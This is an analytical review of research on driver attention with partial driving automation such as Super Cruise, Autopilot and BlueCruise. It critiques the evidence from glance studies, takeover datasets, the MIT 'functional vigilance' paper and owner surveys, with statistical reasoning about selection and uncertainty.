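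The best evidence on disengagements that the car initiates comes from 14 people who each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month in 2018 or 2019. Gershon and colleagues identified 265 of these disengagements in 5,514 miles of driving with Super Cruise on, or about one every 21 miles. Some happened because the car entered a construction zone or another place where the system doesn't work, and others because a component failed or the driver accelerated beyond what ACC could handle. Three quarters were in daylight, and 91 percent were on dry roads.

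The researchers analyzed the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89 percent of them, the car kept controlling its speed, so the driver only had to take over the steering.

In the five seconds before the disengagement, 83 percent of glances were at the road and 8 percent at the instrument panel. In the five seconds after, 68 percent were at the road and 27 percent at the panel. Glances down or at the center stack fell from 5 to 2 percent, so drivers seem to have stopped whatever else they were doing, but they shifted their attention mostly to the panel rather than the road. Some of the panel glances may have been at the steering wheel as drivers reached for it, because the coders counted the wheel and the panel as one area.

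Drivers also shifted their gaze between areas more often, from 845 times in the ten seconds before the events to 1,218 times in the ten seconds after, or from about 4.5 to 6.5 times per event. They looked at the road in shorter stretches. Before the disengagement, 15 percent of these looks lasted longer than about 6.6 seconds, but afterward 15 percent lasted longer than just 1.8 seconds. Off-road glances didn't get significantly longer, so drivers were checking the panel repeatedly rather than staring at it.

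The counts of looks from the road to the panel and back do not match. Before the disengagement, drivers looked from the road to the panel 262 times but looked back only 156 times. Afterward, they looked at the panel 412 times and back at the road 503 times. The researchers most likely counted a shift as "before" if the glance leading up to it began before the disengagement, so the first look at the panel after the car's request would often count as "before". If so, the published 57 percent increase in looks from the road to the panel is too low, and these looks may have roughly tripled, as looks back did.

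In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, the journal version of the study, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer also measured how long the disruption lasted, using an algorithm that detects when a pattern of behavior shifts. Drivers' hand movements settled after 1.5 seconds, by which time most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel. Glances at the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 600 feet.

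Before the disengagement, drivers had no hands on the wheel 78 percent of the time, as Super Cruise permits. They took over in an average of 2.4 seconds when driving hands-free and 1.8 seconds when they already had a hand on the wheel. The 0.6-second difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.026) and could matter in an emergency.

But these times don't measure how fast drivers can react. Timing ended when a driver steered actively enough to change the automation's state, and until then Super Cruise kept the car centered in its lane. A driver who saw an empty, straight road ahead had no reason to hurry. Drivers may also have been more willing to let go of the wheel on easy stretches, where a slow response does no harm, so hand position may not account for the whole difference.

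### Why the eyes move in opposite directions

| | Owner switches Autopilot off | Super Cruise switches itself off |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The driver | The car |
| What follows | Manual driving | Usually ACC, with lane centering until the driver steers |
| Change in glances | Off-road, from 36% to 24% | At the road, from 83% to 68% |
| Hands before the event | None on the wheel in 33% of events | None on the wheel 78% of the time |

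Drivers watched the road more after switching Autopilot off themselves but less after Super Cruise switched itself off, and what they knew in each case may explain the difference. An owner who switches Autopilot off to change lanes knows why it is off and next needs information from the road. A driver whose car switches the automation off may not know what has happened, and the instrument panel is the obvious place to find out which functions are still on and whether Super Cruise is available again.

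*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) found the same reaction in a very different setting. Thirty people travelled on public roads in a car that seemed to them fully responsible for the driving. When the car issued a take-over request, they looked away from the road and toward the instrument panel. The reaction is therefore not unique to Super Cruise. Tesla's reminders similarly drew drivers' eyes to the touchscreen.

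The Cadillac drivers also had less room to improve than the Tesla owners, because they were already looking at the road most of the time, while the Tesla owners had been looking away a lot. The drivers and cars differed too, so the gap between 83 percent and the Tesla owners' figure doesn't measure the effect of Super Cruise's camera monitoring.

It is unclear how dangerous these glances at the instrument panel are. In the Virginia field trial, Russell and colleagues found that drivers responded readily to requests to intervene, and none of these requests was associated with a crash or near-crash. This is reassuring about ordinary requests, but it is weaker evidence about the rare case in which the car ahead brakes while the driver is still reading the display.

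### Failures that the car does not announce

In one kind of event, the driver knew that the automation was about to stop, and in the other, the car detected it. The most worrying case is when neither happens. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls a failure silent if the automation gives no explicit alert, for instance because it has reached a limit that it can't detect or has misclassified an object on the road. The driver then has to notice the problem unaided.

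The MIT researchers' search methods miss most silent failures. One team searched the Cadillacs' data for disengagements that the car had requested, and the other started from moments when an owner switched Autopilot off. If a car drifts toward the next lane while the driver is reading a message and then drifts back, the automation stays on and neither search finds the event. If the driver notices and grabs the wheel, the event counts as driver-initiated, but the glance model covers only non-critical disengagements. MIT's separate analysis of "tricky situations" on Autopilot covers such interventions more directly.

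Researchers also can't time the driver's response to a failure the car hasn't detected, because the car doesn't record when the failure began.

In their recordings, Wang and Zhou picked out 749 takeovers with small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion or a strong response by the driver. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323, a vehicle plainly visible in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or didn't match it. Some of these 97 were probably silent failures. The logs didn't include the internal decisions of the car's own system, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had missed the vehicle.

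Drivers in these recordings seemed to respond to how their cars were behaving. Wang and Zhou used how people braked after taking over to predict how a human driver would have handled the seconds before. They compared this prediction with what the automation did, using the closing speed divided by the gap. A car 30 meters behind another and closing at 3 meters per second has a value of 0.10 per second. If the predicted value for a human driver is 0.09, the excess is 0.01. Each 0.01 of excess was associated with about 20 percent higher odds that the automation would disengage within the next quarter of a second (confidence interval 11 to 31 percent). Most of these disengagements began with the driver braking. The measure improved predictions only slightly, but the result is consistent with drivers watching the gap and stepping in when the car brakes later than they would.

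The danger often continued after drivers stepped in. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision (the time left before a crash at the current speeds) reached a lower point in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

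These clips can't show how often drivers fail to notice, because they all contain a takeover. No camera filmed the drivers either, so nobody knows where they were looking.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied lane keeping assist in 13 car models from three manufacturers. It compared the dashboard's lane-detection display with a separate camera system that observed the same road. The display flagged only an estimated 47 percent of the seconds in which lane markings were hard to detect (confidence interval 34 to 62). In half of the stretches when the separate system had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never changed.

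The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, and these systems may not center the car continuously, so the rates don't apply to partial automation. But they suggest that car-initiated disengagements and warnings don't reliably indicate how often a car has trouble detecting the lane. When the display gave no warning and the driver wasn't steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. Part of that difference may be measurement error, because the position came from the same camera system that was having trouble detecting the lane.

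Drivers' steering didn't show whether they had noticed that the display was wrongly reassuring. Strong steering movements followed 27 percent of the seconds in which the display was wrongly reassuring, compared with 6 percent of those in which both systems detected the lane. The difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how much steering the road required. In naturalistic recordings, a driver who steers at the right moment may therefore only be following a curve.

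In experiments, unlike naturalistic studies, researchers decide when the automation fails. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, cite a study in which drivers doing other tasks responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of their lane more. Their own simulator experiment exposed each of 48 people to six silent failures, so participants probably came to expect failures more than drivers on an ordinary commute would.

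Even so, people in experiments often do badly. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study in which 75 percent of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. In another experiment it covers, even drivers who were watching the road left their lane. Knowing where drivers were looking is therefore not enough to tell whether they would have caught a failure.

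## Did the MIT study show that Autopilot users stay vigilant?

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT tried to measure directly whether drivers catch the automation's mistakes, which glances alone can't show. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), they examined thousands of moments when Tesla owners' cars switched from Autopilot to manual driving and found no case in which a driver responded too late to a difficult situation. According to Business Insider's *An MIT study found that Tesla Autopilot users were better than expected* (2019), the researchers called this surprising because earlier work on how people monitor automation had predicted otherwise.

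The result is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, mainly because of how a situation got into the sample.

### What the researchers counted

In laboratory research, vigilance usually means the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period. The MIT paper used a broader concept, functional vigilance, which covers the ability to detect critical signals and to choose when and where to drive manually and when to supervise the automation. Edward Niedermeyer quotes this definition in a critical article for The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*.

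By this definition, a driver who reads a message on an empty highway but takes over well before a construction zone may be functionally vigilant, while one who keeps watching the road but trusts Autopilot with a curve it can't handle is not. The definition makes some sense, since a supervisor's job is to step in when necessary. But it means the paper didn't test whether drivers watched the road continuously, as partial automation requires.

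The data came from 21 Teslas that covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them (about 112,400 miles) on Autopilot. The researchers searched 18,928 disengagements, about one every six Autopilot miles, for what they called "tricky situations", such as curves, other cars and getting too close to a wall beside the lane. Several people coded each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. Business Insider reports that a response was late if it took more than one second.

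Published summaries disagree about how many tricky situations there were. The paper's abstract gives 8,729, but Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary for the technology site Slashdot, gives 8,682. A breakdown in MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) appears to explain the difference:

| Response | Situations |
|---|---|
| The driver acted before the situation became a problem | 7,869 |
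| Other responses by the driver | 813 |
| **All responses by the driver** | **8,682** |
| Responses by the car | 47 |
| **Total** | **8,729** |

Rei reports that drivers anticipated 90.6 percent of the situations, which matches 7,869 out of 8,682 but not 7,869 out of 8,729 (90.1 percent). So the two totals almost certainly describe the same data, with and without the 47 cases in which the car acted. Of the 8,682 responses by drivers, 4.5 percent were rapid reactions and 4.9 percent were "other".

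Tricky situations made up 46 percent of all disengagements, which suggests that the coders applied the term broadly. Drivers can see most curves coming, so those who take over before a curve show that they know the car's limits, but not that they would notice a stopped truck.

The one-second limit, however, is surprisingly strict. When Super Cruise switched itself off, drivers who already had a hand on the wheel took an average of 1.8 seconds to take over. Although they were often in no hurry, it would be remarkable if Tesla owners had always reacted within a second of the first sign of trouble. More likely, the coders started timing when they judged that the situation had become critical, which would make the limit easier to meet. The abstract describes the coding of timing as "subjective".

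### Why drivers might have stayed alert

The paper offers two explanations: drivers learn what Autopilot can't do by using it, including in places it wasn't designed for, and its errors are frequent enough to keep them from trusting it too much. The owners encountered a tricky situation about once every 13 Autopilot miles, or every 13 minutes at 60 mph, whereas the classic vigilance problem involves waiting hours for a signal.

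A Slashdot commenter who claimed to be one of the drivers described both. They had learned that Autopilot did badly just over the top of a hill, which accounted for many of their disengagements. They also watched for stopped cars, construction zones and highway exits, where the car used to follow the wrong lane markings. This is an anonymous anecdote, but it is consistent with a driver learning the system's limits.

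A more reliable system could make drivers less watchful. If Autopilot got into difficulty a tenth as often, drivers would go more than two hours at 60 mph between tricky situations. NASA researchers saw a similar effect in highly automated cockpits, where pilots found more reliable automation harder to monitor, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*.

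Less watchful drivers don't necessarily mean more danger, however, because

misses per mile = tricky situations per mile × chance of missing each one

If tricky situations become ten times rarer, the number of misses rises only if drivers become more than ten times as likely to miss each one. The MIT data can't show which change would be larger, because all the drivers had systems that made frequent errors. In the Volvo trial, distraction with Pilot Assist increased more in group B, whose cars had more reliable steering, than in group A. This is very weak evidence that drivers pay less attention when the system is more reliable, because both groups drove too little to test the idea.

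Niedermeyer objects to treating Autopilot's wide range of use as a benefit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the lack of firm limits on where drivers could use the system as a contributing factor in the crash that killed Joshua Brown, whose Model S hit a turning truck while Autopilot was on. The MIT paper suggests that the same freedom helps drivers discover what the system can't do.

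Both could be true. Fridman acknowledged the tradeoff in his April 2019 interview with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*), noting that the drawback is letting people use Autopilot almost anywhere. Most drivers may learn from harmless errors on ordinary roads, while a few encounter a harmful one before they have learned enough.

### The hazards that could not enter the sample

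Like the MIT glance studies, the 2019 paper drew its cases from disengagements, so it could not include hazards that the driver never noticed but the car got past. A missed hazard could appear in the data only if it led to a late takeover, a disengagement by the car or a crash, and the data contained no crashes.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this can matter:

| What happens in a tricky situation | Number | In the sample? |
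|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over in good time | 8,700 | Yes |
| The driver notices, judges that Autopilot will cope and leaves it on | 1,000 | No |
| The driver never notices, and Autopilot copes | 300 | No |

The coders would see 8,700 disengagements and no misses, although drivers missed 3 percent of the 10,000 situations. Autopilot handles most situations, so harmless misses are probably far more common than harmful ones. The lost cases also include good supervision, as in the second row. The selection removes most of the evidence that could have shown inattention, but it doesn't show that the drivers were inattentive.

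Drivers using Autopilot do sometimes miss hazards. Consumer Reports describes an NTSB report on a Model S that was following another vehicle in a carpool lane with Autopilot on. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla sped up from 21 mph toward its set speed of 80. It detected a stopped fire truck 0.49 seconds before impact and hit it at about 31 mph. The driver told investigators that he hadn't seen the truck until after the crash. If the truck had been parked a few feet to the side, he would have been just as inattentive, but a study of disengagements would not have recorded it.

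The researchers knew about this problem. Business Insider lists among their caveats that they did not record hazards that didn't lead to a disengagement. The 2019 paper analyzed the seconds around particular events, although Fridman and colleagues had written in their 2017 description of the wider MIT study that understanding how people and automation interact requires looking at much more than that, including entire trips.

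A newer and more varied data set has the same limitation. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers, drawn from the same kind of openpilot recordings that Wang and Zhou used. Most takeovers were early. In clips where the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds, and the median distance from the lane center was only 16 centimeters. This supports the MIT finding that drivers who take over usually do so before an emergency.

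### What zero misses can rule out

Suppose that selection were not a problem and the sample included every tricky situation. Zero misses in 8,729 would still not mean that drivers never miss anything. If each situation has the same chance *p* of a miss, and the situations are independent, the chance of seeing no misses at all is

(1 − *p*)^8,729

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no misses in 8,729 tricky situations is 5 percent. At any higher value, that chance would be smaller. The bound is very close to 3 ÷ 8,729, or 0.034 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The data are therefore compatible with up to one miss in about 2,900 tricky situations.

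The data are consistent with at most about three misses in 112,400 Autopilot miles, or one every 37,500 miles. At that rate, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year, a third of them on Autopilot, would average one miss about every nine years. That sounds reassuring for one driver, but a fleet would have about 27,000 misses per billion Autopilot miles. The true rate could be far lower.

Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* quotes a federal figure of one crash per 436,000 miles for all US vehicles. If drivers missed a hazard every 37,500 miles, the bound given above, and one miss in twelve caused a crash, missed hazards alone would make Autopilot users crash about as often as the average American driver. At the national rate, the MIT cars would be expected to have about a quarter of a crash over their Autopilot miles, so a sample of this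 size would probably contain no crashes whether or not Autopilot made driving safer.

Even the figure of 37,500 miles is too favorable, because situations involving the same driver aren't independent, any more than Anna's or Ben's clips were. The 21 cars supplied an average of 416 situations each. A standard correction divides the number of situations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per car and *ρ* is how strongly situations in the same car resemble each other. Even small correlations make a big difference:

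| Assumed correlation *ρ* | Equivalent number of independent situations | Upper bound on misses | Same bound in Autopilot miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,729 | 1 in 2,900 | one per 37,500 |
| 0.01 | about 1,700 | 1 in 570 | one per 7,300 |
| 0.05 | about 400 | 1 in 130 | one per 1,700 |

Nobody can tell which row is right, because nobody can estimate how misses cluster from a study with no misses. The correction also assumes that every car contributed the same number of situations. In practice, a few people often contribute a large share, and the total becomes less informative as the contributions become more uneven. In Wang and colleagues' data, ten of the 327 drivers accounted for 40 percent of the takeovers.

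A more cautious approach is to count drivers instead of situations. If each car had one driver, zero careless drivers out of 21 would be compatible with up to 13 percent of all owners being careless. Serious inattention may well be concentrated in a few people. In the Model 3 study of attention reminders, one of 14 drivers had 12 of the 16 lockouts. The MIT group wasn't random, and even a random group of 21 would include no such person about a fifth of the time if one owner in 14 behaved like that.

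### The critics and the replies

The researchers recruited volunteer owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Niedermeyer points out that Tesla forums are full of enthusiasts, some of whom own Tesla stock, and suggests that they might drive especially well in a study that could vindicate the car. The researchers concede that their sample was technologically savvy and lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers, but Niedermeyer is right that this caveat doesn't address loyalty to the company. In the interview with Musk, Fridman called the sample "just a small subset" of Autopilot's users.

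Niedermeyer also objects that MIT screened some participants' criminal and driving records and gave them more training than ordinary buyers get. This objection seems mistaken for Autopilot. Those requirements applied to people who borrowed MIT's own cars for a month, and the training Fridman and colleagues describe covers the Volvo and Cadillac systems, not Autopilot. Della Cava (2018) reported in *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, an article on an earlier stage of the same research, that the Tesla drivers were volunteer owners.

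Several Slashdot readers thought that people would pay more attention with a camera pointed at their face. The cars also had window labels warning other people about the recording. The self-described participant, who had the cameras installed in September 2016, replied that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1 percent of the time. That fits the earlier finding that drivers get used to cameras within an hour. However, people who would drive badly on camera may never volunteer, and drivers getting used to the equipment doesn't correct for that.

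The coding was subjective, as the researchers admit. Discussing each case until everyone agrees removes careless errors, but it doesn't show how often independent coders would have agreed, and a group can share the same lenient standard. Such events are hard to judge. When Wang and colleagues had four experts decide whether 500 takeovers were planned or forced, some votes were tied. The experts' final labels matched a rule-based classifier 84 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements were borderline cases, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic.

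The choice of when to start the clock matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues identified 285 takeovers with less than three seconds to a collision or a gap of less than 0.8 seconds to the car ahead. In 59 percent of them, an AI model examining the video found a useful warning sign at least three seconds before the driver acted. This doesn't prove that the drivers were late, because they may have seen the sign and waited, and the model had information that each clip led to a critical event. But if the clock had started at the first visible sign, many of these drivers would have failed a one-second test.

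Researchers can avoid some of this judgment by using the car's motion. Reimer and others grouped hundreds of takeovers in MIT's recordings by how the car moved afterward. For both Autopilot and Super Cruise, the groups included normal, braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers. An evasive takeover isn't necessarily late, but the method gives researchers a repeatable way to find cases to examine more closely.

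The paper came out without peer review. Niedermeyer writes that Fridman blocked Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, on Twitter after she suggested peer review. Niedermeyer also discloses that Fridman had blocked him and that the article gave Fridman no space to respond, so this is one side's account. Reviewers would probably have asked for a confidence interval, as a Slashdot reader did within days, though they might not have changed the count. Outside researchers can't easily recheck the coding, because access to MIT's data generally requires an agreement with the consortium.

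Niedermeyer also suspects a bias toward Tesla. Fridman said in the introduction to the interview that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned a Tesla or its stock. That doesn't show whether the coders judged the clips fairly. An independent group could check by recoding a sample without knowing the original labels.

The software was also old by the time the paper appeared. Rei notes that fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second-generation Autopilot hardware, just as the third generation was arriving, and that most of the miles came from early software versions. If frequent errors kept the drivers alert, this seriously limits what the study can show about later cars. The researchers warned that problems might emerge over longer periods than they had studied.

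### Do the later glance studies contradict the paper?

In later MIT studies, Tesla owners looked away from the road more, and for longer at a time, with Autopilot on. Some of those owners were probably in the 2019 sample too, so these results seem at first to contradict the 2019 finding that drivers stayed vigilant.

But the glance studies recorded where drivers looked, while the 2019 paper recorded whether they responded in time when they took over. A driver can look away on a quiet stretch and still look up before every exit. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, called the glance results interesting but not surprising.

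A rough calculation shows what it would take for both to be true. Suppose a driver looks away ten times a minute, with eight glances of under a second and two of 2.5 seconds. For the first 1.5 seconds of each long glance, the driver is more than a second away from looking back at the road. That is three seconds a minute, or 5 percent of the time. If hazards appeared at random and without warning, the driver would respond late to at least 5 percent of them, or more than 400 of the 8,729 tricky situations.

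The MIT coders found no late reactions, so the hazards can't have been random surprises to drivers like this one. The 90.6 percent that drivers anticipated were presumably easy to foresee. The remaining 390 or so, which required a rapid reaction, are a better test of vigilance, and the same driver should have been late for about 20 of them. Perhaps the owners looked away for long only when nothing was likely to happen. The coders may also have been lenient, or the missed hazards may have passed without a disengagement. We can't tell from the published figures how much each of these contributed.

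The glance studies do contradict a stronger reading of the paper, that Autopilot users keep their eyes on the road. Fridman came close to claiming this when he told Musk that the drivers had been "present looking at the road" to take over. In the 2020 MIT analysis, owners looked away 36 percent of the time before they switched Autopilot off.

Another way to measure vigilance is to give drivers signals at known times and count how many they miss. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used such a detection task on real roads, in four cars including a Tesla Model 3, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Because the researchers control the signals, misses can't drop out of the data as they can in a study of disengagements. But the signals are artificial, and responding to them isn't the same as noticing that the car is drifting.

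### How people used the result

Musk quoted part of the abstract on Twitter soon after the paper appeared. Niedermeyer complains that Musk left out the researchers' warnings against drawing sweeping conclusions about Autopilot's safety, though he adds that this wasn't the researchers' fault. Musk had earlier said that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users, and that the problem was more complacency than misunderstanding of what Autopilot could do. If he was right, the danger lies with people who have used the system for a long time without trouble, and they could easily have hundreds of timely responses on record.

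Some coverage greatly overstated the evidence. Teslarati attributed the findings to data from more than a billion miles driven by Tesla owners, about 3,000 times the distance the study's cars covered. MobileSyrup reported that 7,869 drivers had reacted in time, but that figure was the number of events recorded in 21 cars. Business Insider was more careful and reported that the results did not extend to all Autopilot users or to other systems.

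A driver can ignore the road a great deal without the car ever switching Autopilot off. In the Model 3 study, only 0.4 percent of attention reminders ended in a lockout. So the fact that cars rarely switched the system off at an earlier stage of the project doesn't necessarily mean that drivers were vigilant. In 2018, della Cava reported that the cars had initiated only 0.5 percent of nearly 20,000 disengagements, and took this as a sign that the owners weren't abusing Autopilot.

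Fridman himself told listeners that camera-based driver monitoring would probably help in both the short and long term, and said he and Musk disagreed about this. Musk replied that the question would soon be moot, because Autopilot would be so much safer than a person that human intervention would make it less safe. He said he would be shocked if that took longer than the following year, 2020. Tesla was still adding driver warnings in its December 2023 recall.

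## Do hands-free systems and camera monitoring change how attentive drivers are?

Fridman supports camera monitoring because he thinks drivers pay more attention when a camera tracks their gaze. Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and recent Tesla software all use a camera this way, but they also require drivers to hold the wheel less. These two changes could have opposite effects on attention, since a driver with free hands can pick up a phone more easily, but a camera is more likely to detect them reading it.

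### What each sensor gets wrong

A monitoring system can miss real inattention or warn a driver who is watching the road. Every kind of sensor makes both errors, but in different ways.

| Sensor | Inattention it can miss | Attention it can mistake for inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Steering force | Reading a phone while one hand pulls on the wheel | Resting both hands lightly on the wheel |
| Touch on the rim | Reading a phone with one hand on the rim | Watching the road with both hands off |
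| Camera tracking the head | Lowering the eyes while facing forward | Turning to check a blind spot |
| Camera tracking the eyes | Looking at a phone held up in front of the road | Watching the road while glare hides the eyes |

In Mueller and colleagues' 2021 survey of about 600 owners, nine Autopilot users said the system had locked them out because it failed to detect their hands on the wheel. A Super Cruise user attributed a lockout to sun glare on the camera. Some drivers admitted fooling the monitoring, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

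Ford says the BlueCruise camera checks gaze and head position, even through sunglasses, and detects when something blocks it. But after investigating two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) found that the monitoring missed off-road glances and failed to distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object between the driver and the road, such as a phone.

Still, drivers normally have to look up to stop a camera's warning, whereas they can stop a steering sensor's warning without looking up. Camera monitoring should therefore at least limit how long they look away at a time.

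### How people use Super Cruise

Pnina Gershon and other MIT researchers studied everyday use of Super Cruise in a 2021 paper, *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving*. Control passed between driver and car an average of 9.98 times per drive, according to Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*. Gershon had expected drivers to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway. Drivers generally took over because they preferred to drive, not because they were in danger.

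This suggests that drivers were managing the system rather than forgetting about it. But if the count includes transfers in both directions, ten transfers may be only about five stretches of automated driving. Some may also be ordinary lane changes, because Super Cruise stops centering the car whenever the driver steers. Others are drivers correcting the car. Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026) summarizes a later study of Super Cruise and Autopilot in which evasive takeovers mostly followed unwanted actions by the car, such as braking hard behind a slow vehicle.

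As with the 2019 MIT study of Autopilot, the number of transfers doesn't show where drivers looked in between.

Fleet data give a better idea of when drivers choose to use the system. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected ten months of data from 5,829 model year 2021 cars driven by customers. Drivers used Super Cruise at least once in about 72 percent of the cars, for a total of 2.8 million miles. The odds of using it were 2.1 times as high in free-flowing traffic as when traffic flowed freely only half the time, 2.0 times as high outside cities as in them, and 1.7 times as high in dry weather as in moderate rain. Most drivers therefore seem to prefer using it in easier driving conditions.

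The same cars could change lanes at the driver's request, and drivers used this feature more often than they changed lanes themselves. A repeat of the 2021 study with these cars would therefore probably find fewer transfers of control, even if drivers' judgment hadn't changed.

### How often the camera objects

Drivers got at least one reminder to pay attention in 49 percent of the periods with Super Cruise on. These periods averaged 6.7 miles, so there was at least one reminder about every 14 miles. The Model 3 drivers got one about every three miles, but the difference in rates isn't a reliable measure of the difference in attention. The Super Cruise figure counts several reminders in one period as one, and steering sensors often warn drivers whose hands are on the wheel.

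In 90 percent of cases, drivers resolved the issue before the car issued a takeover request. The cars issued 248,883 takeover requests for various reasons, and 2.1 percent of these escalated to a lockout, in which the driver loses Super Cruise for the rest of the trip. By these figures, a lockout happened about every 540 miles. In the Model 3 study, one happened every 760 miles, though one person caused most of them. On 19 occasions, a car with Super Cruise stopped in its lane because the driver still hadn't responded.

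These numbers come from thousands of ordinary owners, a big advantage over a trial with 14 volunteers. Drivers still had lapses severe enough to trigger a lockout despite the camera. Every car in the fleet had one, so there is no comparison to show whether lapses would be more common without it.

### What owners say they do

The 2021 survey is the main source that compares a hands-free system with two that require hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues asked 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot how often they did various activities with the system on and off. The table gives the percentage who said they did each at least sometimes.

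| | Super Cruise, on / off | ProPILOT Assist, on / off | Autopilot, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds | 44 / 5 | 15 / 8 | 40 / 14 |
| Texting | 49 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 44 / 18 |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 54 / 12 | 22 / 10 | 44 / 19 |
| Watching videos | 5 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 20 / 8 |

Super Cruise users reported the largest increases. The share who looked away for more than a few seconds was 42 percentage points higher with the system on than off, compared with 25 points for Autopilot and 12 for ProPILOT Assist. Among Super Cruise users, 53 percent were comfortable not watching the road while the car drove, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users.

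Super Cruise's camera doesn't seem to have deterred many drivers from doing other things at the wheel. Among drivers who had been doing something else when a reminder came, only 7 percent of Super Cruise users said they did such things less often as a result, compared with about a third of users of the other systems.

Drivers who take their hands off the wheel don't always look away from the road more, though. Some users described the last time they had to step in because the car did something unexpected. Among them, only 53 percent of Super Cruise users had a hand on the wheel at the time, compared with about 76 percent of the others. But 10 percent of the Super Cruise users were doing something that took their eyes off the road, compared with 16 percent of Autopilot users and 9 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. The Super Cruise figures come from about 50 people, so 10 percent is about five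 drivers.

### Does shared steering keep people involved?

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of four vehicle makes to study cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Two of the systems allowed this and two didn't. One system in each pair permitted hands-free driving on certain roads. The lower four rows give percentages of owners.

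| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits hands-free driving | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows cooperative steering | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Think it allows 30 seconds or more hands-free | 45 | 34 | 47 | 38 |
| Drive hands-free most or all of the time | 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Would have no hands on the wheel on a clear road | 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Would have no hands on the wheel near a swerving trailer | 9 | 11 | 7 | 3 |

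The researchers showed owners videos of a clear road, of passing a pickup whose trailer was close to the lane line, and of passing one that had been swerving. After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel near the steady trailer (confidence interval 9 to 61) and 48 percent less likely near the swerving one (22 to 67). There was no real difference on the clear road.

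The absolute difference is modest. About 5 percent of owners of cooperative systems and 10 percent of owners of the other systems said they would have kept their hands off the wheel near the swerving trailer. The great majority of both groups said they would hold it.

Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that if steering switches the system off, drivers may avoid steering because reactivating it is a nuisance. Most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered, which makes this explanation less convincing, though people can pick up a habit without being able to explain it.

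The comparison also has a statistical weakness because it covers 1,260 owners but only four systems, so anything else that Ford and Nissan owners have in common would look like an effect of cooperative steering. On a clear road with the automation off, 27 percent of Ford owners and 29 percent of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side of the lane, compared with 16 percent of Tesla owners and 19 percent of GM owners. The researchers adjusted for this when they analyzed steering, but the difference suggests that the groups have different driving habits as well as different cars.

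### Comparing what people say with what they do

Owners' answers about imagined situations don't match their own accounts of their habits. About a third said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, yet only 4 to 11 percent said they would have no hands on the wheel on the clear road in the video. Perhaps they gave the answer they thought a good driver would give. If so, the trailer results may reflect what owners consider proper more than where they would actually put their hands.

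MIT's recordings support one of the surveys' findings, that drivers let go of the wheel with both Autopilot and Super Cruise. The Volvo trial is less encouraging about shared steering, because the two groups whose updated cars let them steer more without interrupting lane centering still ate and held phones, though they did little hands-free driving.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and BlueCruise

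Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also steers through city streets and intersections, but it is still partial automation. TechSpot reports that earlier versions required drivers to move the wheel periodically, while Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check whether they are watching the road. One owner, an Uber driver who uses the system about 95 percent of the time, described the car stopping for two pedestrians he hadn't noticed. The car may have prevented a crash, but he wasn't supervising it very well.

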